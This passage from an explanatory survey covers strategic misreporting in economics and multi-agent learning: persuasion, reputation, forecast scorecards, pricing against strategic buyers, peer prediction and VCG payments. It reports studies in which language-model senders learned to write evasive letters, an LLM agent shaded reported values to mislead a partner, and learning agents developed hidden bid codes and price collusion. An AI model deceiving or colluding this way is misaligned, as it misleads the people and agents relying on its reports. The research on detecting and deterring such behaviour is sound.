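| Professor's letters | Professor's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|
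| Say nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend the 100 strong students | 100 | 100 |
| Recommend the strong students and 98 of the 200 weak ones | 198 | 2 |

With uninformative letters, the company hires nobody, because an average student is a bad bet. In the last row, a recommended student is slightly more likely to be strong than weak, so the company still does best to hire. If q is the share of weak students that the professor recommends, the company follows the recommendations only if

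1/3 − (2/3) × q ≥ 0

which means that q can be at most 1/2. Economists call this an obedience constraint, and they call the general theory Bayesian persuasion.

Here misreporting nearly doubles the professor's gain compared with honesty, even though the company knows what the professor is doing. In Crawford and Sobel's game, no sender could do better against a fully adapted receiver than by being honest and believed. The company, however, can only hire a student or not, so it can't respond to a less reliable recommendation by hiring the student partially. The professor can therefore recommend weak students along with strong ones until the recommendation is barely worth following.

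The theory also assumes that the professor announces a policy and keeps to it. Otherwise the professor would want to recommend the remaining weak students too. The company would expect that and ignore the letters, which is the babbling outcome again.

Lin and colleagues drop the assumption of a binding announcement. Instead, they add a penalty to the sender's training whenever its messages break a version of the obedience constraint. They then compared several training methods, with at least 15 runs of each:

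- Senders that trained only on their own reward ended up with the uninformative outcome, the worst for both sides.
- A method called DIAL, which trains the sender to help the receiver, reached the honest outcome.
- Senders with the constraint reached the selective outcome, the best for the sender.

So in this test, the sender earned less by simply pursuing reward than it would have by being honest. It learned the profitable mixture of true and false recommendations only when the researchers constrained it to keep its recommendations worth following for the receiver. Applying this constraint requires estimating the receiver's payoffs as well as the sender's. The full version also passes gradients through the receiver's policy, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did. Lin and colleagues defend this access as normal for training in simulation, and argue that the trained sender should persuade any rational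 receiver.

Lin and colleagues could also make the sender more honest by requiring its messages to leave the receiver better off by a larger margin.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the example with language models that wrote actual letters. To imitate the professor's announcement, they copied key parts of the sender's instructions into the receiver's prompt. The sender had trouble hiding or blurring relevant facts, which they attribute to the model's alignment training. They therefore had another model rate how well each letter obscured the truth, and the sender revised its letters in response. Some of the resulting evasiveness came from this feedback the researchers added.

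A sender can also stay credible by keeping each lie small. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew the values of the cells on a map and reported them to a partner that couldn't check. The first agent usually changed a value by one, reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. The partner chose the inflated cells, and the first agent took the valuable ones that were left. The first agent's incentives rewarded individual advantage as well as joint success.

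### How quickly the receiver catches up

A professor who can't make a binding promise may not need one if the company learns from experience. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that when a sender follows a steady policy, a regret-minimising receiver responds almost as if the sender had made a binding promise to follow it. Over a long enough run, the sender earns nearly as much as it would with the best binding promise.

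A sender that changes its policy can exploit the delay. Suppose the company hires recommended students as long as hiring them has been profitable overall. The professor writes honest letters for the first 300 students, and the company gains 100. The professor then recommends all of the next 300, of whom 200 are weak. The company loses 100 on them, but its running total stays above zero until the end, so it hires them all. The professor places 400 of the 600 students, and the company's net gain is zero.

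The professor could also get two-thirds from a steady policy of recommending just under half the weak students, so the switch gains almost nothing extra in this example. But Lin and Chen prove that in some games, a sender that changes its policy over time can do significantly better than it could with any binding announcement. Their result applies to "mean-based" receivers, which favour whatever has earned the most on average in the past.

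A stricter standard of learning removes this opportunity. An ordinary regret-minimising receiver compares its record with what one fixed way of responding would have earned. A "no-swap-regret" receiver also checks, for each action it took, whether another action would have done better on those occasions. Against such a receiver, the sender's average gain can't stay above the level of the best binding announcement, even if the sender knows the receiver's learning method. The proof doesn't cover receivers with private information of their own. Calvano and colleagues' receiver has no delay to exploit.

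### What the receiver can do without the sender

The professor can keep nearly all the benefit because the company's alternative is worth nothing. Suppose the company could instead test the 300 students itself and gain 30 after paying for the tests. It would then have no reason to read letters that left it with a gain of 2, and the professor could recommend at most 70 weak students, for 170 hires in total.

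Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid game where the sender wants the receiver to walk to a red apple and the receiver wants a green one. The sender earned most when the receiver saw nothing, less when the receiver could see its own position, and least when the receiver could also see the green apple. In the disinformation model from the previous section, the sceptical seller could likewise fall back on the price it would charge if it knew nothing about the buyer.

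The team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments could also ignore the self-interested agent's messages, because it still had those of its honest members. Losing all communication would have reduced its return more. Without any messages, the original team's return was only 6% lower in the main coverage task, but 26% lower in split coverage. A receiver that depends on a single sender has no honest messages to use instead, so it may have to tolerate more lies.

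A sender can learn to persuade a receiver even when the receiver has a good alternative source of information. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) consider a receiver that combines the sender's signal with one from another source. The sender can't observe that source and sees only which of two actions the receiver takes. Their algorithm learns to do nearly as well as a sender that knew how the other source worked. The guaranteed upper limit on its average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes about 16 times as many rounds. The result requires the other source to work the same way throughout.

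The receiver can also threaten to ignore the sender's signals. Lin and colleagues point out that the company could refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters are worth following, to force the professor to be more honest later. The company would give up a gain of 2 now for the chance of a gain closer to 100, which makes sense only if it expects to deal with the same professor again.

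## When repeated dealings punish a lie and when they reward it

Suppose the professor writes letters for a new class of 300 students every year, and the company trusts the letters until it discovers a lie, then ignores them from then on. Honest letters place 100 students a year, and uninformative letters place none. A professor who recommends the whole class to a trusting company places all 300, which is 200 more than with honest letters.

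### When a reputation is worth keeping

A lie gains the sender g, and the receiver detects it with probability p. Once the receiver ignores the sender, the sender loses ℓ in every later round, where ℓ is its truthful payoff minus its no-communication payoff. For the professor, g is 2 and ℓ is 1.

With a discount factor of δ, the first round of being ignored costs δℓ in today's terms, the next costs δ²ℓ, and so on. These losses add up to δℓ/(1 − δ). The sender risks them with probability p, so lying pays if

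g > δpℓ/(1 − δ)

The table applies this to a professor with a discount factor of 0.9. The last two columns give the total value over all years for a professor who is always honest and for one who lies every year until the company finds out.

| Chance of detection | Expected future loss from a lie | Total from honesty | Total from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 10 | 10.7 |

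If the company always finds out, the professor would give up 9 to gain 2 by lying, so honesty is the better strategy. If it finds out only one time in five, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the gain, so lying is better. The two strategies are equally good when the chance of detection is about 0.22.

The same condition shows that repetition can sustain honest reporting in Crawford and Sobel's game. A factory with bias b gains g = b² by misleading a trusting retailer. Being ignored lowers its payoff by 1/12 per round, whatever its bias. With a bias of 0.25, a single round allows only babbling. With the same bias in repeated play, if δ is 0.9 and the factory expects the retailer to ignore it after any lie the retailer discovers, the factory does best to report the exact truth as long as the retailer discovers more than one lie in twelve. The retailer loses nothing by carrying out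 this threat, because babbling is an equilibrium.

The threat to stop listening does not deter lying if ℓ is zero or negative. The sender then earns no more from honesty than from being ignored, so any lie with a positive gain is worth trying. On the circle that Noukhovitch and colleagues used, a sender with a bias of 120° loses 120° when it is honest and 90° when the receiver ignores it, so ℓ is −30° and the sender does better when ignored. In the simulated factory of Wang and colleagues, ℓ was −3 or −17 when demand was high and 29 or 105 when it was low, but the retailer kept no record of past reports and could not have made the threat at either level of demand.

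### Building trust in order to spend it

The condition assumes that every lie gains the sender the same amount. When stakes vary, a sender can be honest for years while planning to lie once the gain is large enough, so a record of honesty at low stakes is weak evidence of honesty at high stakes. If the company always detects lies, the professor stays honest as long as a lie gains less than 9. A class ten times the usual size would raise the gain to 20, and the professor would then lie and accept the consequences.

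*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies repeated dealings in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives. Because people can show they are reliable only through their conduct, even a speaker with opposed interests has reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while. The paper also describes when the speaker benefits from using the resulting reputation to deceive the listener.

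In the simplest case, the first lie ends the relationship, because the listener can tell that an honest speaker would never have said it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and market gurus. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a false tip doesn't prove bad faith. Benabou and Laroque find that an opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

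Suppose an honest guru's tips are right 80% of the time and an opportunist's only 50%, because the opportunist sometimes reverses them. An investor starts out thinking the two types are equally likely. After one wrong tip, the investor's probability that the guru is honest falls to 29%. Two right tips bring it back to about 51%, close to where it started, so the opportunist can lie again. The investor will eventually tell the two types apart if the opportunist keeps lying at this rate, but an opportunist who watches the investor's trust can lie less when that trust is low.

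### Scorecards for forecasts

Business forecasts are unreliable in the same way. In November 2004, American Airlines deferred 54 of the 56 Boeing aircraft it was due to receive between 2006 and 2010, at an estimated cost to Boeing of up to $2.7 billion. A supplier in Boeing's position cannot easily tell whether the customer exaggerated its needs or was unlucky.

*Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) models a forecasting game like the one in Özer and colleagues' experiments. Only the customer knows whether demand is likely to be high or low. In a single round, the supplier again has no reason to act on the customer's forecast.

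If the supplier stopped trusting the customer after one suspicious order, the customer would have reason to be honest, but an honest customer would sooner or later have a bad month and lose the supplier's trust. Ren and colleagues therefore let the supplier keep a scorecard over many periods. It checks two things:

- The customer should not forecast high demand much more often than high demand really occurs.
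- The customer's average order should be large enough after forecasts of high demand, and small enough after forecasts of low demand.

The customer earns a point in each period it passes. If the score is too low at the end of the review, the supplier ignores the customer's forecasts for a fixed number of periods, and then a new review begins.

Long reviews help because they let a smaller share of false forecasts go undetected. Suppose that demand is high half the time. A standard statistical test would accept high-demand forecasts in up to about 70% of the first 25 periods, but only 60% of the first 100. A customer could therefore make about five false forecasts of high demand in the first 25 periods without failing the test, but only nine or ten in 100. The customer could hide a false forecast from the check on orders by ordering more than it needs, but the extra units would cost it money.

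A customer who has already earned enough points to pass the review could also lie for the rest of it. In the strategy that Ren and colleagues describe, the supplier therefore ends the review early once the customer no longer has an incentive to be honest.

Ren and colleagues prove that if the review is long enough, the tests are strict enough and the future matters enough, the customer can be honest in equilibrium and earn almost as much as it would with perfect cooperation. The supplier almost never has to punish. The result requires that cooperation leave each side at least as well off as it would be without forecasts, which for the customer means that ℓ is not negative.

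The discount factor in this model also includes the chance that the relationship ends. If the customer values next year at 95% of this year but there is a 10% chance that the two firms will stop dealing with each other, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The professor from the start of this section needs a discount factor above 2/3 to stay honest when detection is certain. If the professor also values next year at 95% of this year, a 30% yearly chance that the relationship ends lowers the discount factor to 0.665, just enough to make lying the better choice. Ren and colleagues therefore expect honest forecasts to be rarer in industries where firms come and go quickly.

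Sun Microsystems, Intel and Toyota have used scorecards of this kind, but to rate suppliers' performance rather than customers' honesty. In the model, demand is either high or low and is drawn afresh each period. If demand stayed high for a year, an honest customer would fail the check on how often it forecasts high demand.

### A ration of reports

The supplier could limit how many high-demand forecasts it accepts from a customer instead of punishing the customer for making too many. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that limits of this kind can make honest reporting the best strategy even without punishment or payment.

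In one of their examples, a seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with each value equally likely. Both report their values. If the buyer's report is higher, they trade at the average of the two reports. With a single object and an honest buyer, a seller who values it at 0.1 gains 0.25 on average by telling the truth and 0.32 by reporting 0.3. The higher report loses the sale if the buyer's value is 0.2, but raises the price if it is anything else.

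Now suppose the two parties trade many objects, and each must use every possible report on exactly a fifth of them. To report 0.3 for an object worth 0.1, the seller must then report 0.1 for an object worth 0.3. The seller still gains 0.07 on the first object but loses 0.11 on the second, because it sometimes has to sell that object for less than it is worth.

Such a ration would also stop the factory from exaggerating in Crawford and Sobel's game. Suppose the factory has a bias of 0.1 and two warehouses, one holding 0.2 and the other 0.6. If the retailer trusts its reports but requires it to use 0.2 and 0.6 once each, the factory can only choose which warehouse gets which figure. Its total loss is 0.02 if it reports honestly and 0.34 if it swaps the figures. The bias no longer affects its choice, because the ration fixes the total of the two reports.

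The ration also forces a few lies. A seller who values 23 of 100 objects at 0.1, but may report that value only 20 times, has to misreport three of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of such forced lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and that every equilibrium then gives all parties nearly the payoff they would get if everyone's preferences were known. The original paper's bound on the number of lies was too tight. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosened it without changing the main result.

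Whoever sets the ration has to know how often each value occurs, and the decisions must be independent. In this mechanism, the parties also report on all the decisions at once. A factory that reports month by month would have to ration its reports without knowing its future stock, and it might have only false figures left to send in the last months.

### A known last round

A reputation is no use after the last round, so a professor about to retire will lie to a company that still trusts the letters. A company that knows the retirement date will ignore the final year's letters. The professor then has no trust to lose in the year before and will lie then too, so the company also ignores that year's letters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the company ignores the letters from the start.

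This unravelling requires the single-round game to have only one equilibrium. With a bias of 0.1, Crawford and Sobel's game has two, and the factory loses 0.041 in the more informative one and 0.093 under babbling. The retailer can therefore promise to play the informative equilibrium in the last round if the factory has been honest, and to ignore the factory's report otherwise. In the round before last, a detected lie gains the factory 0.010 but loses it 0.052 a round later, so the factory does better by being exactly honest if δ is above about 0.19. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the retailer has no equilibrium better than babbling to promise.

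### Buyers who refuse a good price

All these arrangements depend on a listener who responds to a lie by trusting the sender less. A seller who is learning what to charge instead rewards some lies with a lower price. When a buyer refuses a price, the seller concludes that it was too high and lowers it, even if the buyer would have gained from the purchase and the refusal was therefore a misreport.

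Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.8 in each of two rounds, and the first price is 0.6. If she accepts, the seller asks for 0.7 in the second round. If she refuses, the price falls to 0.3.

- Accepting both times gains her 0.2 now and 0.1 later, worth 0.2 + 0.1δ.
- Refusing first gains her nothing now and 0.5 later, worth 0.5δ.

Refusing raises the buyer's total payoff if δ is above 0.5. In the reputation condition, g and ℓ are both negative here, because the lie lowers her payoff by 0.2 at first and the seller's response then raises it by 0.4. Patience therefore leads this buyer to lie, although it kept the professor honest.

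Comparing misreporting with silence is a stricter test. If the seller kept the price at 0.6 whatever the buyer did, the buyer would gain 0.2 + 0.2δ by buying twice. A buyer with a discount factor between 1/2 and 2/3 therefore does best to mislead the learning seller, but would prefer a seller who learned nothing.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem in online advertising, where many auctions attract only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's minimum price alone determines what the bidder pays, and the same advertiser may return thousands of times a day.

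Minimising regret does not protect such a seller. Suppose the advertiser values each slot at 0.8 but accepts only prices below 0.05. A regret-minimising seller learns that higher prices earn nothing and ends up charging just under 0.05. It has no regret, because no other fixed price would have earned more given what this advertiser refused. The better the seller is at minimising regret, the sooner its price falls.

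Some methods that learn faster are even easier to fool. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that a single lie is enough to fool a seller who searches for the buyer's value by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. A buyer with a value of 1 who refuses the first price of 0.5 convinces this seller that her value is below 0.5, and the seller never asks for more than that.

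### Sellers that are harder to fool

Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. They call this loss strategic regret and propose two ways to keep it low when the buyer is impatient.

The simpler method starts at a price of 1, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about 1% per refusal. A truthful buyer with a value of 0.8 starts buying after 23 refusals, at about 0.80. A buyer who plans ahead waits until one more small cut is no longer worth the delay. The results depend heavily on her patience:

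| Buyer with a value of 0.8 | Refusals before she buys | Price she then pays |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 23 | 0.80 |
| Strategic, δ = 0.9 | 32 | 0.73 |
| Strategic, δ = 0.99 | 92 | 0.40 |

The other method is for buyers whose value changes from round to round. The seller tries every price for a while, then charges the one that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trial, because her choices no longer affect the price. During the trial she might lie, but each time she does, she misses a purchase she wanted. The seller makes the trial longer than accurate estimates require, so that an impatient buyer would lose more than she gained by lying throughout.

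No pricing algorithm works reliably against a buyer who values all rounds equally. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's total loss is at least a twelfth of the sum of the buyer's discount factors. When δ is 0.9, this sum never exceeds about 10, however many rounds there are. Without discounting, it equals the number of rounds, so the seller keeps losing a fixed share of each round's revenue. A seller who charged random prices would soon learn what such a buyer is willing to pay, but could not profit from it, because the buyer would change her behaviour as soon as the seller tried to use it.

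Later work has looked for learners that give buyers less influence. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and underbids for several days to bring the price down. In their model, each buyer submits a sealed bid and then buys if the seller's price is no higher than the bid.

In Huh and Kandasamy's model, the seller learns from only a few rounds, chosen in secret, so any one false bid probably has no effect on later prices. In a small share of rounds, the seller also posts a random price. If that price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.3 loses an average of 0.125 in such a round, because she misses purchases she would have gained from. If she bids 0.7, she loses an average of only 0.005. The loss grows with the size of the lie, and Huh and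 Kandasamy prove that bids are approximately truthful in every equilibrium.

The guarantee still requires buyers to discount the future, and it weakens as they become more patient. The algorithm's running time also grows very quickly as the permitted error shrinks. Huh and Kandasamy show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm of this type can avoid such a trade-off between speed and accuracy, even when buyers are honest.

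Buyers can also mislead a seller about who they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers who set each customer's price from observable features. A customer who knows the rule can change those features, at some cost, to look like someone who would pay less. Standard pricing algorithms then charge too little, and more data doesn't help, because customers adjust their features to whatever rule the seller adopts. The remedy is to estimate the manipulation along with demand. For a while, the seller sets prices that don't depend on the features, so customers have no reason to disguise them. It can then compare returning customers' features with and without an incentive to mislead, and use the difference to correct later prices.

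A learning bidder can also be exploited. As Zhao (2026) recounts in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that an auctioneer who keeps changing the rules can take all the potential gains of a bidder who uses multiplicative weights or a similar method. Even an auctioneer who only adjusts the minimum price can earn more than the best single auction would bring in.

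Such a bidder may have failed to misreport when it should have. If it learns separately for each value, its bids at a value of 0.8 can earn it less than its bids at 0.6 would have. Some protected learners therefore check whether they would have done better by acting as though they had a different value. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a method strategically robust if the seller can't exploit it to earn more, on average, than the best single auction would. Zhao proves that any regret-minimising method has this property if the bidder learns what share of its possible values to assign to each bid, instead of learning a bid for each value.

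### What a learner needs to acquire these strategies

The theory usually assumes that the sender knows how the receiver will react. A program that learns by trial and error has to discover how the receiver reacts, and three features of the program's design determine whether it can.

The agent needs a record of past reports and their outcomes. The professor's program, for example, could keep separate estimates for years when the company trusts it and years when the company ignores it. Without that distinction, it can't learn that being trusted is worth more.

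The program also has to count future payoffs. With a discount factor of zero, it compares 3 for a lie with 1 for honesty, and lies whenever the company trusts it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection, the correct estimates are 10 for honesty and 3 for a lie, because the program earns nothing in the years after a lie.

Finally, the program has to experience the punishment often enough to learn how bad it is. Suppose it starts by assuming that being ignored is worth 10, the same as being trusted. A lie then appears to be worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, more than honesty. The program will keep preferring the lie until its estimate for being ignored falls below about 7.8. If the company never forgives, the program learns this too late to use it, unless the simulation restarts. Punishments that end, like those of Ren and colleagues, give the program a chance to use what it has learned.

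A buyer's program faces the same difficulty in reverse. Its first refusal costs 0.2, so a program that counts only the current round will learn to accept every price below its value. To learn that refusing is profitable, it has to refuse, see the lower price, buy at that price and credit the gain to the earlier refusal.

### Pricing agents that learned to punish

Agents can learn punishment strategies of this kind, at least when they compete on price. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, describe a line of experiments, including a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors, in which Q-learning sellers often learned to charge more than the competitive price. The sellers could see recent prices, and their dealings had no fixed end. If one seller cut its price, the other started a price war, and after a while both returned to high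 prices.

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether this also happens when the last round is known. Two simulated airlines sell a limited number of seats over 20 periods. Each sees the last prices and both airlines' remaining seats, then chooses one of 15 prices. Some pairs learned by PPO, the method the electricity generators used in an earlier section, and others by DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the PPO pairs averaged 0.43 and the DQN pairs 0.23.

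Both should have been zero by the argument about the last round. The DQN agents learned to undercut each other near the end, when the rival had no time left to respond, but the undercutting did not spread to earlier periods. Collusion tended to increase when Friedrich and colleagues made the episodes longer, which fits the idea that collusion depends on having time to punish.

To look for punishment directly, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price partway through an episode. The other responded with only a small cut, and both soon returned to high prices. Over the episode, the first agent broke even on the cut and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit, so the punishment was just about large enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

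High prices alone would be weaker evidence, because some researchers attribute them to agents that stop exploring too early and get stuck. Friedrich and colleagues also cite work in which prices approach the monopoly level without any threats. In their own experiments, the two agents competed at first, when both were acting largely at random, and raised prices together only as they explored less.

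A false report is harder to punish than a price cut. The airlines see each other's prices immediately, so they detect every cut. If they detected only one cut in five, a punishment of the same size would remove only a fifth of the gain. The airlines also have nothing to misreport, since they can see each other's seats. Hiding the seats did little to prevent collusion, but the agents still could not send reports about them.

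### Auction agents that found cooperation and lost it

Google DeepMind researchers did combine private information with messages in an auction experiment. Their paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a training method that rewards each of an agent's steps only for its immediate results and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. They put the experiment in an appendix because its results were inconclusive.

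Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for each auction and, when it won, earned the difference between its limit and the price. In some versions, the agents could exchange comments. The researchers arranged the limits so that each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions.

Suppose the limits are 10 and 8. If both agents bid up to their limits, the first wins at about 8 and gains about 2. If they tell each other their limits and the agent with the lower limit doesn't bid, the first can win for a penny and gain almost 10. The roles are reversed in another auction, so both do better. But an agent with a limit of 8 could claim a limit of 12, win for a penny and gain almost 8 in an auction it should have lost.

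The agents could deter such lies by checking how often each claimed the higher limit. Each was supposed to have it half the time, so an agent that claimed it more often would reveal that it was lying, as under Jackson and Sonnenschein's ration. An agent would then do best to save its claims for the auctions where its limit really was high.

As Farquhar and colleagues expected, agents trained on one auction at a time bid up to their limits. The researchers expected agents trained on the whole series to learn to cooperate. During training, these agents found several ways to share what they knew. Some stated their limits openly, and some hinted that they would not push hard this time. Others always opened with a half or a quarter of their limit. In one hidden code, an agent opened with 0.0001 if its limit was above its usual average and 0.01 if it was below.

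Rewards rose sharply when the agents tried these strategies, but none of the strategies lasted. The agents trained on the whole series ended up bidding to their limits, like those trained on single auctions. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the training set-up, in which both agents were changing at once and the episodes were long. They do not say whether any agent misstated its limit during training, so the cooperation could have broken down because of lies or because the training was unstable.

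The airlines had an easier task than the auction agents, which discovered that honesty benefited them but did not stay honest. The airlines chose from 15 prices and could see what their rival had just done. The auction agents had to agree on a code, believe each other's statements and connect a concession in one auction with a reward in a later one.

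## Payments, penalties and checks that make truthful reports pay

The auction agents in the previous section had to enforce honesty among themselves, and their cooperation collapsed. A designer who controls the rewards can instead set them so that truthful reports earn more than false ones. Each way of doing this also tests whether misreporting depends on reward, because if it does, agents should report differently once the reward changes.

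### Charging each agent for the harm it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG) extends the second-price auction to choices among many outcomes. Every agent reports what each outcome is worth to it. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent

payment = best total the others could have had without this agent − total the others get in the chosen outcome

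Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, A and B. The first bidder wants only A, which is worth 6 to it, and the second wants only B, which is worth 5. The third bidder values both items together at 9 but either one alone at nothing. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second creates a value of 11, so the rule chooses that allocation.

| Bidder | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment | Gain |
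|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The first bidder wins A with any report above 4, and pays 4 whichever such report it makes. If it reports less than 4, it loses an item worth 6 to it. The third bidder could win only by claiming that the pair was worth more than 11, and would then pay 11 for something worth 9 to it. A bidder's report affects what it wins but not the price it pays for it, so no bidder can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the rule to learning agents and notes that the second-price auction is a special case.

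Designers of multi-agent training use a similar formula called a difference reward, which gives an agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken some default action. The gains in the table have the same form. For example, the first bidder gains 2 because the total is 11 with it and 9 without it. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats VCG as a difference reward in which the default action is not taking part.

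The match is exact only if the others can change their actions when the agent leaves. A standard difference reward holds their actions fixed, so B would still go to the second bidder, nobody would take A, and the first bidder would get credit for 6. The incentive is the same in both cases because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's action. The agent benefits from reporting truthfully because its reward now includes the others' gains. The subtraction only reduces what the designer has to pay out or, in training, the noise in the agent's reward.

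VCG has several weaknesses. The payments don't balance, since the bidders in the example pay a total of 7, and returning that money according to their reports could give them a new reason to lie. The rule is also open to collusion. If the first two bidders both report 9, the others' total is 9 with or without either of them, so both win for free. Neither gains from its own exaggeration, but each lie cancels the other bidder's payment. A rule that rewards honesty also doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to be honest, as the losing bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction showed. When today's choice affects later rounds, the payments have to cover future harm as well. The dynamic pivot mechanism described in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) is designed to do this.

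### Paying for agreement

VCG works when agents report their own valuations, but a factory's stock also affects the retailer's profit. A designer who calculated the retailer's loss from the reported stock would be relying on a figure the factory may have misreported.

Peer prediction scores reports by comparing them with one another. Suppose two inspectors visit a warehouse every week and each reports whether it is mostly full or mostly empty. In 40% of weeks both see "full", in 40% both see "empty", and in the other 20% they disagree. Each inspector earns 1 point if the two reports match, but loses 1 point if their report matches the other inspector's report from the week before. This penalty removes the reward for always giving the same answer.

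| What the inspectors do | Average payment to the first |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| The first reverses its reports, the second is honest | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Both always say "full" | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both reverse their reports | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove that no such payment scheme can guarantee honesty from every pair of regret-minimising agents if it uses only a fixed number of past rounds. Two agents can follow a sequence of reports unrelated to what they see and still have no regret.

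The payments in the table do work for a narrower class of learners, which choose by comparing the total each way of reporting would have earned so far. One example is multiplicative weights with fixed settings. Feng and colleagues prove that two such learners end up either both honest or both reversing their reports. An outsider can't tell which from the reports alone, but could by also knowing which answer was really more common. In the example above, however, both are equally common. The study's simulations add little support, because the code drew the inspectors' observations from the wrong distribution and counted agreement on uninformative answers as convergence.

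### Truthful Self-Play

Ohsawa (2023), in *Truthful Self-Play*, added peer prediction to reinforcement learning. The agents share one neural network. After each step, the training program gives the sender a higher score the more likely the network would have been to choose the receiver's action given only the sender's message. The receiver's action stands in for the truth, which the program never checks. The program then adjusts the scores to add up to zero, so they move reward between agents without changing the total.

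Ohsawa's smallest example shows how much weight the scores need. The state is 0 or 1, and each of two agents sees it with probability λ. They exchange messages and then guess the state. Each earns c if both are right and 0 if both are wrong. If only one is right, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. When c is below 1, an agent that knows the state gains 1 − c by misleading a partner that doesn't, and Ohsawa shows that ordinary training pushes it towards lying every time.

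Now suppose the sender loses β whenever its partner's guess contradicts its message. A partner that has seen the state will guess correctly and so expose a lie. Lying stops paying when

λ × β > (1 − λ) × (1 − c)

When c and λ are both 0.5, β must exceed 0.5. If the agents see the state only one time in five, lies are exposed less often, so β must exceed 2.

This calculation assumes that an uninformed partner believes what it hears. With c and λ at 0.5, the two agents together average 0.31 when lies are believed and 0.81 when messages are honest. But a partner that kept learning would start to assume the opposite of messages that were always false. Since the agents' interests conflict whenever only one of them knows the state, they would have no reason to settle on anything better than babbling (messages that carry no information), which gives them an average of 0.56.

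Ohsawa also tested larger tasks. In one, hunters with limited vision search a grid, and those that reach the prey split the reward, so a hunter may lose by revealing where it is. In another, cars with limited sight try to cross a junction without colliding. Two more tasks, a search with a split reward and a battle, come from the video game StarCraft. The table shows the average loss and standard deviation over three runs for the same network (IC3Net) trained with and without the peer scores.

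| Task | Without peer scores | With peer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three hunters | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Five hunters | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| Five cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| Ten cars | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 12.8 ± 2.5 |
| Twenty cars | 216 ± 132 | 133 ± 18 |
| StarCraft search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft battle | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

The average loss fell in all seven tasks, but by more than both standard deviations in only two, the three-hunter task and the battle. Ohsawa also tracked honesty in the three-hunter task and reports that the peer scores elicited truthful messages there. In the other tasks, the extra reward may have helped for reasons unrelated to honesty. The agents share their weights, so the results don't show how independent learners would respond.

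### Charging each side for the other's losses

A simpler remedy is to make the sender pay part of the receiver's loss. Suppose the factory in Crawford and Sobel's game pays w times the retailer's loss on top of its own. Its payoff becomes

−(a − θ − b)² − w(a − θ)²

This is highest when a = θ + b/(1 + w), so the charge reduces the bias from b to b/(1 + w) but never removes it. When b = 0.1 and w = 1, the bias falls to 0.05, and messages can distinguish three intervals instead of two. On Condorelli and Furlan's 0.05-step grid, exact honesty becomes stable once w reaches 3.

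Wang and colleagues used a charge of this kind, a collaborative reward that penalises each firm when the other runs short. They preferred it to profit sharing, which they consider unrealistic between separate companies. But a charge can discourage a false report only if the sender chose the report and the receiver acts on it. In their lying regime the reported figures were random, and when demand was low the two firms together lost about 145 with or without the charge.

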